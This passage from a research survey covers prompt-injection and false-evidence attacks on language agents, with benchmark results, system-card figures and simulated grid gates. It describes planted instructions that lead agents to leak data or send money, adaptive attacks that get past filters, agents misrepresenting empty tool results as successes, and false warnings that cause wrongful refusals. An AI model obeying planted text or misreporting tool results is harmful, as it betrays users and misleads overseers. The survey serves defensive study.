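Much of the disagreement is about *load shedding*, in which the grid automatically cuts off selected customers, though not hospitals, before the frequency falls far enough to disconnect generators. Huang and colleagues tested its effect on the same nine-point model by raising demand 15%. All the generators disconnected without load shedding, but with it, the grid cut off 15% of demand and every generator stayed connected. Soltan and colleagues had acknowledged that they hadn't fully modelled such mechanisms and that their cascades might be the worst case.

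The two teams also treat overloaded lines differently. Huang and colleagues say the earlier simulation removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity, whereas real lines can carry some extra power for a while. Their own relays disconnect a line after a delay, which is shorter for heavier overloads. But under the settings they list, the delay begins only when the load reaches twice the line's limit, a generous assumption that makes disconnections less likely.

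Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 1% rise in demand could cause a cascade. Operators must run a grid so that it survives the loss of any single component, such as a large power station. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 MW. Huang and colleagues concluded that the modelled Polish grid didn't meet this standard. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated this argument, pointing out that extra demand sends power along different lines than a lost generator does, so a grid that can survive losing a generator may not withstand a rise in demand.

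Huang and colleagues make the better case about a well-run grid under a widespread attack, but they didn't rerun the Polish model with their protections, so the two results for a 1% rise come from different grids. The choice of grid matters because Soltan and colleagues' own results changed drastically between the 2004 and 2008 Polish grids. The effects in the newer study also aren't trivial. Cutting off 5% of demand on a grid of that size means losing about 4,100 MW, a major power cut that the protective rules would cause by working correctly.

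Huang and colleagues also spread the hijacked devices evenly across the grid, leaving attacks concentrated in one area to future work. Soltan and colleagues' most efficient attack instead raised demand in some places and lowered it in others, keeping the total about the same. With roughly 80,000 devices, it cut off 85% of demand in the 2008 Polish model. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) proposes defences against line failures caused by manipulated demand. Huang and colleagues' model also assumes that every protective device works, though they note that some real blackouts began when a misconfigured device failed to work.

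## Experiments with instructions planted in a language agent's environment

Attacks on a language agent are much easier to test in a laboratory than attacks on a water plant, because the agent's whole environment can be software. Researchers can fill an inbox with invented emails, plant a command in one of them, let the agent work, then reset everything and repeat the test thousands of times. Nobody repeated any of the SWaT attacks. The measurements for language agents are therefore more precise, but they can still mislead, since a low success rate may only mean that the attacks were poor.

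### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT appeared. People already knew that users could persuade a chatbot to break its developer's rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that other people could attack it too, because a model connected to a search engine or an inbox also reads text written by strangers. They planted commands in such text and tested them on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and on applications they had built. In some demonstrations, the assistant tried to extract personal details from its user, and in others it emailed the planted text to new victims. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but didn't measure how often it would work.

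### How a benchmark scores an attack

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, turned such demonstrations into a repeatable test. It simulates an office with email and files, a bank, a travel booking service and the messaging app Slack. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr explain how it works in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In an invented banking example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants money sent to a different account. The researchers put the attacker's command somewhere a stranger could have written it, in this case the bill. After the agent reads the file and finishes making its tool calls, a short program uses the simulated bank's records to check whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money reached the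 attacker.

The answers to those two questions are independent. An agent that makes both payments has completed the user's task but has also obeyed the attacker. One that notices the command, ignores it and pays the bill has succeeded on both counts. One that notices the command and stops work altogether has resisted the attack but left the bill unpaid.

AgentDojo has more than 900 such pairs and scores the two questions separately. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. *Utility* is the share in which it completed the user's task, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. The attack success rate is misleading by itself, because an agent that did nothing would get zero, the best possible score. Weak models can look safe for a similar reason. Hofer and colleagues suspect that Gemma3-4B, a small open model, resisted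 attacks partly because it struggled to follow any complicated instructions.

Because the program checks the final records, an attack doesn't count as successful if the agent announces a transfer but gets the account number wrong. AgentDojo also gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as an ordinary request, to check that the agent can carry it out. Checking the final records can't detect harm that doesn't change them, such as bad advice to the user. Researchers have also had to design separate experiments for deceptive content that contains no command.

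### Attacks through web pages

Two studies from 2025 planted content in web pages. Both used models that developers have since replaced, so the success rates they reported don't apply to current agents.

Liao, Mo and colleagues presented the *Environmental Injection Attack* at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. The attacker controls part of a web page, but not the agent or the user's request, and tries to get the agent to enter the user's personal details where the attacker can collect them. Liao and colleagues tested the attack on 177 steps from tasks on realistic websites, with models including OpenAI's GPT-4V. It obtained a specific personal detail in up to 70% of cases, and the user's full request in up to 16%.

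*WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) targets agents that look at screenshots of a web page. The attacker controls the page's code and uses it to change the colours of pixels on the screen. The pixels don't have to spell out any words, so the attack plants an instruction only in a loose sense. Wang and colleagues found it highly effective on several open models, and much more effective than earlier attacks. Anyone can study the inner workings of an open model, unlike those of the leading commercial models.

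An attack developed on an open model may not work on other models. Hofer and colleagues tested this with planted text that they had tuned to a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The attack succeeded in less than 2% of trials against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though one version reached 7.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against larger models from the same family as Qwen3-4B, its success rates were 22 to 36%.

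### Longer tasks and automated attackers

Agents now do much longer jobs than those in AgentDojo, where a task takes about four steps. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *ToolHazard*, whose tasks take nearly 16 steps on average. A language model wrote its 28 simulated environments, which have 512 tools in total. Another model then searched each environment for places where an outsider could write something that the agent would read during its task. The researchers tried six styles of planted instruction on seven models.

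| Model | User's task completed under attack | Success of the least effective style | Success of the most effective style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70–81% | 1% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41–78% | 1% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80–83% | 4% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64–76% | 5% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75–87% | 1% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55–66% | 12% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34–41% | 4% | 43% |

The least effective style, which earlier benchmarks had used, was the same for all seven models. Testing only that style would have made GPT-5 look almost immune. The ranking of the models also depends on the style. One style succeeded less often against GPT-5 than against Gemini 3.1 Pro (45% to 63%), while another succeeded much more often (51% to 23%).

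These percentages include partial successes. Mou and colleagues split each of the attacker's goals into several conditions and counted the share that the agent met, so 50% could mean that half the attacks worked completely or that every attack met half of its conditions. They also found that agents followed planted instructions more often when the instructions appeared early in a task, and when the tool returned free text instead of a structured format such as JSON.

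Hofer and colleagues got a different result for GPT-5. They used a language model to write planted text and revise it in response to the target's behaviour, and tested these attacks on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. Their best attack succeeded in 45% of trials against Qwen3-4B but in under 5% against GPT-5. It's odd that attacks adapted to the target did so much worse than ToolHazard's ready-made styles. ToolHazard's partial credit probably accounts for some of the difference, and its longer tasks may account for more, since they give an agent more to read and more chances to go wrong. AgentDojo has also been public since 2024, so developers may have trained their models on similar attacks. Nobody has run both sets of attacks in both benchmarks, which would help separate these explanations.

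The success rate of under 5% is less reassuring than it looks, because when Hofer and colleagues prepared their attack in four separate runs, at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the task pairs. The rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the planted text. The attack designed to work across many tasks succeeded against GPT-5 in 4.7% of trials when GPT-5 wrote the text, about twelve times the 0.4% rate when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote it. A published success rate can therefore go out of date simply because attackers gain access to better models.

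### The developers' own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic publish results for their newest models in *system cards*, long safety documents that accompany a release. Both use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in which people try to trick AI agents. For the benchmark, Gray Swan selected about 1,800 entries that worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make agents steal data, delete it, compromise a computer system or spend money without permission.

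Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on the first try and 1.0% of the time within 15 tries, compared with 6.5% within 15 tries for the previous model, Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% within 15 tries, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figures don't cover Fable 5.1's successor, which was released in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

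The comparison between the two companies is rougher. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic turned off its filters for planted instructions but left on the classifiers that block dangerous requests, which redirected 23% of the trials to an older Claude model. The benchmark is also harder on models that were targets in the competitions, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. For this reason, Anthropic leaves out its own models that were targets.

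OpenAI also reports an internal test in which the share of indirect attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting failures by a factor of about 18. However, the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra had been trained against a very similar attacker. Gray Swan's benchmark is better evidence because other people wrote the attacks.

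Another OpenAI test planted instructions on a simulated message board that an agent could find while doing a browsing task. The messages encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of trials. Astra read or used the board in 27% of trials but never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol follows such instructions in ordinary use.

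The downward trend has exceptions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. The CAISS researchers complain that Anthropic disclosed this quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and they found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for environment manipulation.

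### Filters and trained resistance

Developers have two main ways to lower these rates without restricting what an agent can do. A *filter* is a separate program, often a smaller model, that flags anything in incoming text that looks like a planted instruction. In *trained resistance*, the developer shows the model many attacks during training and rewards it for ignoring them while finishing the user's task.

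Filters and trained models can both do well against a fixed list of attacks, but a stronger test is an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran such attacks on twelve published defences, including filters and trained models. Some of the defences were meant to stop planted instructions and others to stop jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two simpler defences, which mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it, had held the success rate of fixed AgentDojo attacks to as little as 1%, but adaptive attacks got past them more than 95% of the time.

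Urbina and colleagues had made much the same argument about the SWaT plant nine years earlier. Anthropic now warns against relying on fixed attacks and cites Nasr and colleagues. Its tests of Fable 5.1 show how much the results depend on the attacker. The filters in the last column are "probes", which inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Without probes | With probes |
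|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed attacks from competitions | 0.1% of first tries | Not tested |
| Coding | Automated, 200 tries at each scenario | 9.26% of tries, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of tries, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding | A stronger version of the same attacker | 56.87% of tries, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | Automated, 200 tries at each scenario | 0.07% of tries, 2 of 14 scenarios | No change |
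| Web browsing | Fixed attacks found on an older model, 10 tries each | 2.64% of tries, 10 of 110 scenarios | None succeeded, with a second filter on the agent's actions |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the stronger attacker's successes in coding, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38 without them. The probes therefore made the attack harder but made few scenarios safe. The system card's executive summary includes the good result on Gray Swan's benchmark, while the 56.87% appears only in the body of the document.

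The 56.87% doesn't really describe Fable 5.1 either, because every successful attack was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier meant to stop people using Fable 5.1 for hacking diverted about 64% of the requests in that test to Opus 4.8, and roughly nine in ten of those attacks must have succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is impressive, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the rest may have been easier to resist. Users still get the combined system, in which a safeguard against hacking has increased their exposure to planted instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

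It is debatable whether this attacker is too strong or too weak to be realistic. Gray Swan let it practise on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers don't know exactly what job an agent is doing and risk detection if they keep trying. But the attacker had practised on earlier Claude models and didn't adapt to the newest one. That may partly explain why the older Opus 4.8 did so badly. It also means the results are not a worst case for Fable 5.1, and an attacker who could study the probes might get past them more often.

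Public research on trained resistance shows smaller gains than the developers report. Mou and colleagues used their synthetic environments to train Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for finishing the user's task and penalising it for carrying out the attacker's. The attack success rate fell from 36% to 18% on their own benchmark and from 29% to 18% on AgentDojo, which they hadn't built. The model also completed more of its users' tasks than before, so it hadn't become safer by refusing to work. But 18% is still high, and the tests used fixed styles of attack. An attacker who adapted to the trained model could probably succeed more often.

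### A low rate over many attempts

The usual objection to a falling success rate is that an attacker only has to succeed once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Fable 5.1's rate for a first try on Gray Swan's benchmark was 0.1%. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 1.5% after 15 tries, about 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 tries, *p* would have to be about one in 100,000. Demonstrating a rate that low would take roughly 300,000 trials with no failures. In Gray Swan's test, Fable 5.1 failed in five of about 7,100 trials.

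The assumption of independence greatly affects the likely number of victims. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 people whose agents all use the same model, and the success rate is 0.1%. If the agents' responses are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one victim, and probably no more than two. If the email instead works on every copy of the model or on none, there is a 0.1% chance of 1,000 victims and a 99.9% chance of none. The average is one victim in both cases. Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between, because copies of a model are identical but inboxes and tasks differ.

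Repeated tries at one target aren't independent either. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, when it controlled a computer through its screen. A single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would predict an 86% chance of at least one success after ten tries and near certainty long before 200, but the reported figure after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The attacks must have failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. The 200-try figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios, so the figures probably rest on a small sample. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 tries against the same model failed.

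The formula therefore overestimates how fast the danger grows for one well-protected target, which weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. Trying repeatedly helped the attacker in nearly all of these tests, often by a large factor. Limiting the number of tries would help defenders, as Anthropic's point about detection implies, but the limit is hard to enforce because anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent and practise on their own account. No victim would notice the failures there, although the company might.

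### Whether the problem can be solved

In a December 2025 post about defending its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to online scams.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a more technical reason in the same month, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A PLC similarly treats its level input as a number. The NCSC argued that a language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, so planted instructions may never be preventable in the same way. It advised developers to reduce the risk and limit the damage a deceived model can do.

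Both statements are older than Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the rates have fallen a long way since. But the NCSC's argument is about the lack of a guarantee, and no number of successful trials can provide one. The argument applies only to the model itself, so a system like CaMeL can still guarantee, from outside the model, that a stranger's text won't add new tool calls.

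## Experiments with false facts and false warnings

A false fact is the closest software counterpart of a false sensor reading. It contains no command for a filter to find. A language agent that acts on it can follow its user's request faithfully and still do the wrong thing. In 2026, several research groups measured how often such attacks work.

### False search results and circular references

The experiments in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* use a program called POTEMKIN, which sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. Researchers at Imperial College London carried out more than 11,000 runs with five agents, all built on models from 2024.

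In the first attack, the agent received ten passages of evidence about a claim and judged whether the claim was true. With no false passages, the agents' verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time on average. One false passage raised this to 40.2%, three raised it to 55.8%, and five raised it only to 57.9%. Increasing the number from three to five affected models differently. DeepSeek-V3's error rate rose from 50.7% to 66.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 43.3% to 36.2%.

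An attacker evidently doesn't need to control a majority of the sources. Ten gauges on the same tank can be checked against each other, but most of ten search results may barely mention the claim in question. A passage the attacker wrote about that claim may then be the only direct evidence the agent has.

Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most often (54.8%), followed by formal academic prose (42.4%) and rumours (36.9%). The paper also reports that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was hedged, as careful scientific writing usually is (14.5% against 6.8%). But this difference appears to rest on about ten errors against five, which is very little evidence for a general "punishment of honesty".

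The second attack used a real network of scientific papers and their references. The researchers added fake papers that cited one another in a circle, then asked the agents for a literature review. An agent that followed the references could go round the circle until it used up its ten tool calls, whether or not it believed anything in the fake papers. After entering the circle, most agents spent between 44% and 73% of their lookups on fake papers.

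| Model | Wrong verdicts with five of ten passages false | Runs that entered a circle of fake papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| *Newer models* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
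| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama properly used the tools in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered a circle in 7 of those 8, so its 5.6% doesn't mean that it was hard to fool.

The paper concludes that resisting one kind of deception doesn't predict resisting the other. Its main evidence is that a statistical model trained on one attack was barely better than chance at predicting when the other would succeed (0.55 and 0.58 in the two directions, where 0.5 is chance). This suggests that the two attacks succeed for different reasons, but agents that are good at resisting one may still be better at resisting the other. In the table, the models that made fewer errors with false passages also tended to enter fewer circles, in both generations. The abstract's claim that resistance to one attack "often increases vulnerability to the other" is therefore too strong.

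Ten models are too few to settle the question, but the advice to test for both is sound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest error rate with false passages but still entered a circle in 58% of its runs.

The newer models, which the researchers tested on about 100 tasks each, handled false passages better, with an average error rate of 42.5% compared with 58.4% for the 2024 models. They entered circles about as often as the older models (leaving out Llama), although GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wasted less than 20% of their lookups in them. The newer models also have successors by now.

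### One false article at the top

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small fictional internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The laws, companies and studies in them were invented, so an agent had to search to find the answers. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one false article, written for the question, at the top of the first search results. All the true articles remained available, and the agent could use its tools for up to 100 rounds.

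GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Accuracy also fell sharply for o3 (from 48.4% to 16.7%), o1 (from 39.0% to 8.4%) and GPT-4o (from 27.2% to 3.8%). Two smaller models got almost nothing right in either condition. The models' stated confidence stayed high. GPT-5 made barely more tool calls (an average of 6.61, up from 6.45), even though the prompt had told it to be sceptical and compare sources.

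One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. Four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, and one false article gave $8.7 million. GPT-4o read the false article, stopped searching and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still chose the false figure.

People who used the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. They answered only 50 questions from one of the four worlds, and Shah and Ozgur present the result just as a check that the questions were answerable. The result still shows that the true evidence was not too hard to find.

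Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat a high position in the search results as a sign of reliability, but they tested only the top position. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the position for agents that run many searches and then write a long report. These agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the false documents were at the front of the results and in 64.5% when they were at the back. In both experiments, the false content was written for the exact task, so its relevance may have influenced the agents more than its rank. Position could still matter for an agent that reads only one article.

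Zhu and colleagues found that a single false document raised the share of reports endorsing the false conclusion from zero to 54.7% across all their set-ups. Further documents added little, whereas in the POTEMKIN tests the average error rate levelled off only after three false passages. Timing mattered more than the number of false documents, and a false document had the most effect when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

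Before the experiment, five models with search access checked every false document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of these models also powered the agents. They often failed to detect the falsehoods when writing a report, even though they had detected them when asked to check the documents.

### Questions the agent could already answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether 14 models would give up correct answers. They rewrote the results of real web searches to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time on average, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

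A model whose training data ended a year ago should usually accept search results over its remembered answer about who is chancellor, because the officeholder may have changed. But the rate was above 50% even for facts that never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the false results.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the questions. These stronger models repeated the wrong answer about half the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time when they had known the right one.

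Some models mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning but still used the false result. When a code-execution tool returned wrong arithmetic results, two Qwen models did this in 88% and 96% of the runs where they gave the wrong answer. In well over half of those runs, they had also written down the correct value. Across the search and arithmetic tests, models that adopted a false result warned the user only 4.2% of the time.

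In arithmetic, six models adopted wrong results from the tool 40.2% of the time, but only 1.8% of the time when the same results came from the user. The set-ups differed in other ways too, including whether the model had access to tools, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models trust tools more than users. Trusting a working calculator is sensible, but the same trust is dangerous if an attacker controls the tool.

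### The price of trust and the price of doubt

Developers connect models to tools partly because models may make up evidence when they have none. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools that never returned a usable value. The agents never made up a result when the tool reported an error, but they misrepresented the result in up to 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success and returned something empty, garbled or out of date. Similarly, a sensor that reports its own failure is much safer than one that sticks at a normal value, as the gauge at Buncefield did.

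An agent that relies more on its sources makes up less, but it also accepts more false information from them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured both effects by giving the same agents true evidence, no evidence or misleading evidence. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely answers matched the correct ones, GPT-4o scored 65.8 with true evidence, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading evidence. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7.

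These scores give a rough idea of how reliable a source has to be. Call them *T* for true evidence, *N* for none and *M* for misleading. If a share *p* of tasks gets true evidence and the rest get misleading evidence, searching is better than not searching when

*p* > (*N* − *M*) / (*T* − *M*)

For GPT-4o, *p* must be above 79%, while 44% is enough for Qwen2.5-7B. The stronger model needs a more reliable source because it already answers more questions correctly on its own, so false information can turn more of its correct answers into wrong ones.

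Both thresholds are probably too high for ordinary use, since the misleading condition was extreme. Every search returned paragraphs from the wrong pages. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may often have run out of steps without treating any false information as true. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were accurate, Qwen2.5-7B's score recovered to 39.1.

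Making agents more sceptical can also make them worse at ordinary tasks. POTEMKIN tested a filter that rejects text with improbable wording, which cut the success rate of false passages from 41% to 22%. Telling agents to scrutinise what their tools returned cut it to 14%. But the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 83% to 48% with the filter and to 54% with the instruction, because the agents also rejected good evidence.

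Yang and colleagues found that gentler methods achieved less. Asking six models to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered the adoption of false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with genuine results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Asking them to check conflicts with further tool calls did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered adoption only to 70.0%, perhaps because the further searches could return the same false answer.

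Even if an agent detected all the bad evidence, it would still have to find the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a check that rejected nearly all the misleading text, but the agent improved only a little because it then had to rely on what it already knew. Their evidence for this is tentative, but Fawzi and colleagues proved something similar for plants monitored by sensors, where finding the true state requires many more uncompromised sensors than detecting an attack does.

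### When caution is the rule that causes harm

An agent that can't tell whether its information is true could stop and ask, but most agents do this too rarely. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one task and stop at the other. The 17 models they tested were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in only 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

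An attacker can also exploit the obvious remedy, an instruction to put caution first. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) took 51 of the tasks where the agent should act and planted a false compliance warning in a document or message the agent would read. The official records still showed no reason to stop. A wrongful refusal here means the agent completed the task without the warning but not with it.

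Xiao then tested a remedy on 15 document tasks. Xiao labeled each record with its source and prompted the agent to check an unverified warning against official records, or against the document's own content, before refusing.

| Model | Wrongful refusals, ordinary prompt (51 tasks) | Wrongful refusals, caution first (51 tasks) | Completed despite warning, ordinary prompt (15 tasks) | Completed, caution first (15 tasks) | Completed, warnings checked (15 tasks) |
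|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 67% | 33% | 73% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest of the three models to fool until Xiao prompted it to be careful. Without a false warning, it completed 96% of the tasks under either prompt, so the extra caution did no visible harm unless someone exploited it with a false warning. GPT-5.4's result is less clear, because the cautious prompt also made it fail more tasks that contained no warning.

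Under the cautious prompt, the agent was to stop and report if it found any sign of risk. The planted warning counted as one, even though it was presented as unverified, so an agent that stopped was following its operator's instructions. The fault was in the rule, which let a single unchecked input halt the work, much as MCAS let one sensor's reading push the plane's nose down.

Xiao classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, and the warning was partly a planted instruction because it forbade the agent to proceed. The commanding tone seems to matter. In seven document tasks with a legal hold that the agent was supposed to respect, DeepSeek V4 Pro always stopped when the text was a forceful prohibition and never stopped when it only stated the facts of the hold. The other two models also stopped more often for the prohibition, but with so few tasks, their differences could be due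 to chance. DeepSeek showed no such difference in seven publishing tasks.

Checking the official record worked because the attacker couldn't write to it. When Xiao forged the labels so that the false warning appeared to come from a trusted source, the agents stopped in at most 20% of the 15 document tasks, about as often as with honest labels. But when Xiao also changed the official record to show that approval had been withdrawn, they stopped in 93% to 100% of the tasks.

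Stopping is correct in that case. The record is the best evidence the agent has about whether it may proceed, and an agent that overrode it would also override a real withdrawal. The agent is like an operator whose three tank instruments all show the same false level. Only a source the attacker can't reach, such as a phone call to the person who gives approval, could reveal the change.

Xiao ran most conditions only once, on just 15 tasks, so each task accounts for almost 7 percentage points. The increase for Gemini 3 Flash is too large to be chance, but its true rate under the cautious prompt could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%. GPT-5.4 judged which responses counted as refusals, including its own.

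The remedy did less well in 16 publishing tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 38% of them with checking, 31% with the cautious prompt and 50% with the ordinary prompt. Xiao also supplied the labels, whereas a real system would have to work out where each record came from.

The attack couldn't reach 12 of the 63 tasks that Xiao originally considered, because their tools accept only fixed fields and discard any other text. But a false value in one of those fields would still get through, as it would with a PLC's numeric input.

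### What short laboratory tasks leave out

The researchers placed their attackers' content in search results or a document that the agent was sure to read. A real attacker has to earn or steal that place, so the 54.7% adoption rate doesn't measure how often an agent would be misled in ordinary use. But the researchers prepared their false content in advance, and an attacker who could watch an agent's responses and revise the content might do better, as adaptive attackers do with planted instructions.

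An agent in a fictional internet also can't use what it knows about real publishers, though that knowledge might help less than one would hope. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, and told the models to consider the labels. Average adoption of the false results stayed between 71.1% and 72.4% whichever label they used.

Longer tasks could help an agent by giving it more chances to come across true evidence, which repaired most of the damage in Zhang and colleagues' test, or hurt it by giving it more chances to build on an early mistake. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required finding a fact and then calculating with it. Accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results and about 20% to 26% when both tools returned false ones.

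Most of these experiments end when the agent gives an answer or a report, before anyone acts on it. A person might notice that the $8.7 million penalty looks wrong, or might put it in a contract. Xiao's experiments stop at the agent's refusal, before the delay has any consequences, which could be trivial for a draft report and serious for an urgent payment. The environments also don't respond as a physical process would. A thermostat's next reading depends on what the boiler has just done, so a mistake can grow with every cycle or become obvious when the room gets too hot.

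## Simulated physical plants run by language agents

When a language agent runs a physical process, each action changes what it reads next. If it lets too much solar power onto a line, the voltage rises, and if it switches off an air scrubber, carbon dioxide builds up. In 2026, several researchers tested attacks on agents that run simulated plants. An attacker can feed such an agent false readings, as with a PLC, or plant text for it to read, as with an email assistant. Two of the studies seem to disagree about which method is more dangerous.

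### A gate that is only as good as its model

When a language agent helps run a power grid, its proposed actions usually have to be approved by a *gate*, a check outside the agent. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes such a gate for a simulated grid with 14 connection points. The gate calculates the state of the grid after the proposed action and rejects the action if, for example, a line would carry more than its rated power. It doesn't use the text that led to the proposal, so clever wording in a planted instruction doesn't help an attacker get an action past the gate.

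In 500 simulated attacks, 421 of the proposed actions were unsafe. The gate released none of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious text released 210. Rafy used the gate's own model of the grid to label actions as unsafe, so the perfect score shows only that the software applies its rule correctly, as Rafy acknowledges. The proposals came from a random program that Rafy had set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, rather than from a language model.

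The more informative test introduced errors into the gate's model. The gate approved 5.6% of unsafe actions when measured demand was off by up to 20%, and 30% when the real lines could carry 20% less power than its records showed.

### False solar readings on a local power network

An attacker may be able to deliberately make the gate's model wrong. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated this on a feeder, the local network that carries electricity from a substation to customers. In strong sunshine, the feeder's 26 solar systems push up the voltage, so the operator caps their output. When the operator receives a request to raise the cap for a group of systems, it has to decide whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its normal value.

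The simulation contains a true feeder, which determines whether a request is really safe, and the operator's model of it, which comes from readings and records. The agent and the gate both rely on the operator's model, so an error in it may lead the agent to propose an unsafe action and the gate to approve it. Xia calls this a *shared-evidence failure*. The water tank has the same weakness when its safety system uses the PLC's level sensor.

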